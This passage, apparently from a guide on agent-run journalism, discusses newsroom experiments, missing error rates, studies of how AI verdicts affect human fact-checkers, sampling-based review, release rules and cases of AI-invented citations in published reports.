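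Mediahuis similarly limits its experiment to "first-line" news, the routine reports of what happened, so that its 2,000 journalists can spend more time on interviews and original reporting. Tobitt describes the plan in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting*. Some agents choose stories from a database of parliaments, news agencies, companies, campaign groups and politicians' posts. Others write and edit the text, check it for legal problems, check the facts and find pictures. A monitoring agent follows the public debate about the story and suggests subjects for original articles. A person reviews the story before publishing it.

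A slide from February 2026 puts the legal check before the fact-check. If the fact-check changes an accusation, the legal agent will have approved a sentence that no longer exists. The order should be reversed, or the legal check should be repeated after the last edit. The editor who reviews the article at the end should also get the fact-checking agent's objections, what happened to each, and links to the passages behind every accusation. An editor who sees only a polished article will find it hard to judge whether the agent missed something.

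Mediahuis calls its results "very encouraging" but gives no figures. *AI at work* (2026), by the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA, also describes the experiment and includes a warning that fully autonomous systems remain unreliable.

### What the missing error rates leave open

None of these outlets seems to publish an error rate or a correction rate, so we can't judge from the descriptions of their safeguards whether their reporting is accurate or careless. The information they do publish is easy to misread.

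Moj Kraj, for example, publishes only 20 to 30 of its roughly 100 daily drafts, but the number of rejected drafts doesn't show how many errors remain. Suppose 30 of 100 drafts contain a factual error, and the filter rejects 75 drafts, including 24 of the faulty ones. It has caught 80% of the faulty drafts, yet 6 of the 25 published stories are still wrong. That is 24%, not much better than the original 30%, because the filter also rejected 51 drafts without factual errors. Those rejections may have been justified, since the checks also cover language, tone and neutrality.

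A correction rate would help, but it is at best a lower limit on an outlet's error rate, such as 1% for an outlet that corrects 20 of 2,000 articles. An outlet with few readers, or one that ignores complaints, may correct almost nothing. A newsroom with many prompt corrections may therefore be more trustworthy than one with none.

Outsiders can find individual errors, as Fanpage.it's *Il caso del giornale senza giornalisti, dietro c'è solo un'intelligenza artificiale* did at We News, another Italian site written by agents. A story about a man found dead in a town near Milan carried a picture of a seaside town, and the text seemed to be a reworded article from the newspaper *Il Giorno*. The wrong picture shows that the site's checks let an obvious error through, but not how often that happens.

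According to La Mia Finanza's *Il caso We-News e il giornalismo senza giornalisti* (2026), Italy's Order of Journalists also complained to the communications regulator and the justice ministry that We News had no registered editor legally responsible for it. The Order objects that nobody with professional duties verifies the sources or accepts responsibility for the result. It doesn't object to journalists using AI for research or drafts. Merket and Salmeri do both accept responsibility by name, which gives an injured person someone to complain to but doesn't make the next story more accurate.

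The best outside evidence on AI and news concerns a different kind of product, AI assistants that answer questions about the news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems.

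These figures describe consumer assistants from 2025, not agent-run newsrooms, and the assistants had to answer whatever the journalists asked. A newsroom can choose its subjects, run a separate verifier and hold back a weak story, all of which should reduce errors. But it may also have to decide whether a leaked memo is genuine, which an assistant summarizing published news does not. The study's method would transfer to newsrooms better than its figures would. Outside journalists could grade a few hundred articles from RuntimeWire or Redazione Zero against the original sources without access to either system.

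## Organising the human review

Outside journalists can grade articles after publication, but someone has to decide beforehand whether a report is fit to publish. In the invented water report, 179 claims remained after the verifier's work, and 8 of them were unsupported. Checking all 179 at ten minutes each would take a person about 30 hours. Most teams will want to spend less time than that, so they have to choose what the reviewer reads.

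### What the reviewer should receive

A reviewer who gets only the finished text has to work out which sentences matter and then find their sources. The evidence record and the traces already contain most of this information, so the agents can compile it into a packet for the reviewer.

| In the packet | Invented example | What the reviewer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The claims on which the conclusion rests, each beside its source passage | "The 2019 renewal cut the bulk price by 1.2%", next to the clause in the signed contract | Reads the passage and the text around it |
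| Disputes between agents | The critic objected that a town in the price comparison owns its reservoir, but the writer kept the comparison | Decides which agent is right |
| Searches that found nothing | Three searches for how many pipes the company has replaced | Decides whether the resident needs to know |
| The checkers' measured error rates | The verifier caught 9 of 10 changed figures but only 3 of 10 invented causes | Reads causal claims with more suspicion |

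The agents should copy the disputes word for word, so that a summary can't soften them.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026) describes an interface for answering questions about research papers that shows claims and evidence side by side. A user who clicks on a claim in the answer sees the matching claim from the paper with its evidence. The interface also lists relevant claims that the answer left out, which would help a reviewer find omissions. Because a model does the matching, the reviewer still has to read the passage.

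A decisive claim is one that would change the conclusion if it were false. The reviewer should list the decisive claims before looking at the agents' list, because an agent that overlooked a premise while writing will probably leave it off its list too. Suppose the two lists together contain 25 of the 179 claims.

### Why a clean verdict can make review worse

In the invented case, it would be better to write at the top of the packet that the verifier misses about 40% of unsupported claims, so there are probably about 8 left. "All 179 claims passed verification" is true, but it doesn't help the reviewer find the 8 unsupported claims, because they have the same verdict as the 171 sound ones. It can also lead the reviewer to look less carefully.

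An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, shows how large the effect can be. They asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three short science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person had one of three kinds of help:

| Help | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers judged correctly | Wrong answers caught |
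|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 46 | 86% | About 74% |
| The three most relevant paragraphs | 33 | 83% | About 81% |
| A language model's explanation | 25 | 81% | About 40% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. People with the explanation missed 60% of the errors, compared with 26% for people with the article. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because people with the explanation also rejected fewer correct answers. Someone who measured only overall accuracy might therefore conclude that explanations save nearly half the time with little loss of accuracy, and overlook the increase in missed errors, which a reviewer is there to catch.

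The test conditions put explanations at a disadvantage. The prompt told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but the instructions told participants that the model was a different AI that would check the answer. A verifier that tries to reach the right verdict should mislead people less often. People in the explanation group also couldn't open the article.

That last restriction may explain why *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no such harm from explanations. Its 208 participants saw an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, with two source documents one click away. They accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation didn't significantly change these rates, but it did reduce reading. 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.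 Everyone saw a verdict, so the study can't show the effect of the verdict itself.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by asking people to judge sentences from the Gemini model's answers and showing different groups different parts of an AI checker's output. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with search results and quotations. No version that included the checker's verdict significantly improved accuracy.

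When the checker was right, verdicts with reasoning raised accuracy from 71% to as much as 86%. When it was wrong, they made people significantly less accurate than people without help. The interface repeatedly warned people that the checker could make mistakes, so adding a warning to a clean verdict probably won't fix this problem. Quotations alone raised accuracy to 79% when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. In a later round, when participants had more practice, the quotations no longer helped and the full output with verdicts made participants less accurate.

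The newest evidence supports this. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, ranging from factual questions to whether an agent's plan was safe. On items the model got wrong, groups of three people were right 37% of the time without help but 21% when the model suggested candidate answers. With a second kind of help, accuracy on such items was 22%, compared with 36% without it. Accuracy on items the model got right was higher with either kind of help, so overall accuracy barely changed. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may account for some of the drop.

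Experts seem to resist wrong verdicts better. Huang and Ribeiro had specialists judge claims from research reports, first on their own and then after seeing an agent's verdict and evidence. The published percentages fit a total of 143 test claims, which gives the counts here. Experts gave up the right answer on only 4 of the 23 claims where they had been right and the agent wrong. They changed to the right answer on 32 of the 40 claims where they had been wrong and the agent right. But on the 16 claims that both got wrong, seeing the agent's work never led the expert to the right answer.

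Those specialists knew the field and had committed to an answer before seeing the agent's. A team can easily copy the second condition by having the reviewer read the claim and its passage, then record a verdict before opening the part of the packet with the agents' verdicts and disputes.

### How many claims to check

The reviewer could check a random sample of the 179 claims. If 8 are bad, the chance of missing all of them in a sample of n is

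P(miss all 8) = C(171, n) / C(179, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Assuming the reviewer recognizes every bad claim in the sample, this gives:

| Claims checked | Time | Chance of missing all 8 | Bad claims found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 h 20 min | 38% | 0.9 |
| 60 | 10 h | 3.5% | 2.7 |
| 179 | 30 h | 0% | 8 |

Checking a sample of 60 claims nearly always reveals that the report has bad claims, but it leaves about five of them in place. It also has a two-in-three chance (119/179) of missing any particular claim. If the whole conclusion depends on the price cut, that is too high a risk of missing an error in it. A reviewer with time for 60 claims should therefore check all 25 decisive ones and a sample of 35 from the other 154.

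Finding no errors in a sample does not rule out errors in the rest of the report. If 11 of the 154 secondary claims were bad, a random sample of 35 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The reviewer can find more errors by sampling more heavily from the types of claim that the verifier checks poorly. With the more realistic mix of errors used earlier to test the verifier, more than half of the errors it missed would be invented causes, so the sample should include more causal claims. The reviewer then has to adjust the sample's error rate for this weighting before applying it to the whole report.

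The reviewer's sample should include some claims that the verifier passed with high confidence, as well as those on which it was unsure. Reviewing only the uncertain claims worked for Jain and colleagues, who raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI checker alone to 91.3% by giving people just the low-confidence sentences, with quotations, and combining their votes. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human help, and even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than the better of the people or the model alone.

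Reviewers also overlook errors in claims they do check. Of Huang and Ribeiro's 143 test claims, 120 contained planted errors. The specialists judged 87 claims correctly on their own, so they caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors. If the water report's reviewer recognizes 60% of bad claims, the chance of finding no bad claims in a sample of 60 rises from 3.5% to 16%.

A team can measure this by planting a few errors among the claims the reviewer checks, as Huang and Ribeiro did. They told the specialists there would be hidden tests and tied full payment to passing them. The planted errors should go in a copy of the report so that none can end up in the published version.

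The ten-minute estimate comes from the annotation study by Hirsch and colleagues, who paid graduate students $35 an hour. At that rate, checking 60 claims once costs $350. The full process takes longer. Four annotators worked about six hours each on 50 sentences, or nearly half an hour per sentence across its two readers. Huang and Ribeiro needed over 400 hours for 944 claims, about 25 minutes per claim. They note that a single hard claim can take hours, so ten minutes is realistic only if the right passage is already in the packet.

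### When reviewers disagree

People agree less about the quality of a report than about its citations. Kappa was 0.71 for Hirsch's annotators, who judged citations. In the study of rubrics trained on expert preferences, experts chose between pairs of reports, and their kappa was only about 0.43, assuming their choices were evenly split.

Some disagreements come from an unclear claim or a mistaken answer key. Huang and Ribeiro tested their verifier on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human verdicts, and it agreed with 84.6% of the verdicts. After checking the disagreements against the evidence, they estimated its real accuracy at 94.7%, which would mean that only about a third of the disagreements were the verifier's mistakes. They were judging their own verifier, but blind rechecking of disagreements on another dataset gave a similar result.

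For the 25 decisive claims, two people should read each claim and its passage without seeing each other's verdicts. If they disagree, a third person decides from the passages the first two relied on. Hirsch and colleagues also used two independent annotators and an arbiter. For the water report, this means 50 readings of decisive claims and 35 of sampled ones, or about 14 hours before any arbitration.

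If two readers each catch 60% of bad claims and their errors are independent, together they will catch 84%. Real readers miss some of the same claims, so a second reader adds less than this. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, individual judgements were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five or six people was right 80.6% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of five people would have been right about 90% of the time.

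Requiring everyone to agree before changing a verdict isn't clearly better than using an arbiter. Huang and Ribeiro tried accepting a correction only if both a human and an agent approved it. Accuracy rose slightly in one round and fell slightly in the next, because the rule blocked good corrections as well as bad ones.

An arbiter can't settle every dispute about a conclusion. Suppose one reader compares the price with the old contract and the other compares it with prices in neighbouring towns, as the two agent teams did. Calling the terms "fairly good" would hide the disagreement, so the report should give both comparisons and let the resident decide which matters more.

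### What reviewers missed

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report for which Deloitte had charged AU$440,000. The report reviewed the computer systems that automatically penalise people on welfare. It included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment and references to papers that don't exist, according to *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story on Castanet.

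Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors and told the media. A book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university, first caught his attention because he had never heard of it and the title didn't fit her field. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* quotes a September 2025 email in which Deloitte confirmed that AI tools had caused errors in the footnotes and reference list.

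TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI* reports that the revised version dropped more than a dozen false references but kept the recommendations. The department said the substance hadn't changed. Rudge replied that nobody can trust recommendations built on such a foundation. The recommendations may still be right, but removing a false reference doesn't supply evidence for the claim it was attached to. Rudge pointed out that the invented quotation was worse because it misstated the law in what was effectively an audit of legal compliance.

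Rudge recognized the false book because he knew the author's work, but a catalogue search would have alerted a reviewer who didn't. Sampling is the wrong method for this kind of error. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a report in which 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect, according to researchers cited by iAfrica. A reviewer who opened 20 footnotes at random would have missed all 26 incorrect ones about one time in three, while code can look up all 492.

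Code could also have caught the main errors in a second Deloitte report, on merging universities in Western Australia. According to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which relays reporting by *The Guardian*, the report listed costs of $514 million and $145 million but gave their total as $399 million. The correct sum is $659 million. The government was told that the errors didn't affect the conclusions, but a reviewer should ask to see the conclusions recalculated before accepting that.

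Academic reviewers have also missed invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found 100 invented citations in 53 of them, about 1%. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined all the papers from three language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference.

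*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing-education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. One reference in the study had a real title and venue but listed the wrong authors, all well-known researchers in the field. A reviewer who recognized the names could easily have believed it was real.

These counts show that three to five readers can all miss the same invented reference. They don't measure what share of invented references reviewers catch, because they exclude papers rejected or corrected during review. Reviewers concentrate on whether the research is good, and each may assume someone else has checked the references. A team should therefore give every check to a named person or program. People still have to confirm what the program finds, since only 30 of the 464 suspicious references in the computing-education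 study could be verified as invented.

### Publish, return or reject

The reviewer needs a release rule before the review starts, because it is easy to excuse an error when the deadline is close. For the water report, with 25 decisive claims and a random sample of 35 others, the rule could be:

| Decision | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | All decisive claims hold, the conclusion follows from them, and at most 1 sampled claim is bad | The team corrects the bad claim, and a named person approves publication |
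| Return | A decisive claim needs better evidence or narrower wording, a dispute about one is still open, or 2 to 5 sampled claims are bad | The team repairs the report, and the reviewer draws a new sample |
| Reject | A source or quotation is invented, the conclusion collapses once a decisive claim is corrected, or 6 or more sampled claims are bad | The team starts again or drops the report |

If several conditions hold, the most severe decision applies. An unfinished review counts as "return", so that a report can't be published just because its review missed the deadline.

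The rule allows no bad decisive claims, because a single one can overturn the conclusion. It also allows no invented quotations, even in minor passages. A wrong figure may come from misreading a real page, but an invented quotation has no source at all, which makes the rest of that agent's work suspect. Before rejecting the report, someone should still search by hand for the source of any quotation that appears to be invented.

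The limits for the sampled claims are a compromise. Assuming the decisive claims are fine and the reviewer recognizes every bad claim in the sample, the rule gives these results:

| Bad claims among the other 154 | Publish | Return | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| 6 | 59% | 41% | Under 0.1% |
| 15 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 31 | 0.2% | 23% | 77% |

A report with 6 bad secondary claims has a better than even chance of publication. Allowing no bad claims in the sample would lower that chance to 21%, but it would send back more than half of the reports with only 3 bad claims. A newspaper making accusations should probably accept that trade-off, while a company preparing an internal briefing might not.

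Reviewers who overlook errors make the rule more lenient than it looks. If they catch only 60% of bad claims, a report with 15 bad claims gets published 37% of the time instead of 10%. A team that measures a detection rate this low should tighten the limits or have two readers check the sample too.

The new sample after a return matters because the team will have fixed the claims the reviewer found. Resampling needs a limit, because a report with 15 bad claims that nobody had improved would still have about a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. After two returns, the reviewer should either reject the report or check every claim.

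### Keeping a log of corrections

The team should log every error that a reviewer finds before publication or a reader finds afterwards, along with the check that should have caught it. Three entries for the invented team might be:

| Error | Who found it | Why the checks missed it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "current" price was from 2023 | A reader, after publication | The verifier compared only the number with the source | New criterion: every price has a date. Outdated prices join the planted-error test |
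| "Because" joined two unrelated events | The second reviewer | The verifier is weak on causes | Reviewers check every causal claim |
| A total in a table was €200,000 too high | The water company | The code checked sums only in the text | The code now checks tables too |

A reasonable policy is to correct each error in the report at once, but to change the criteria only if the error was serious or the same kind has occurred before. If every small slip added a criterion, the judge would soon be checking hundreds of items, most of them trivial.

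The criteria also need version numbers, because the same work may score 80% under the old list and 70% under the new one. Huang and Ribeiro attach every result to a version of their benchmark and keep a record of changes. They also plan a new expert review whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed, because many small revisions can fit a benchmark to the tendencies of the systems that proposed them. A rubric revised mostly from the verifier's flags could drift in the same way, so errors found by outside readers deserve extra weight.

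The log can show when the release rule needs changing. If readers keep finding serious errors in claims that nobody marked as decisive, the reviewers' lists of decisive claims are too short, and a larger random sample won't fix that.
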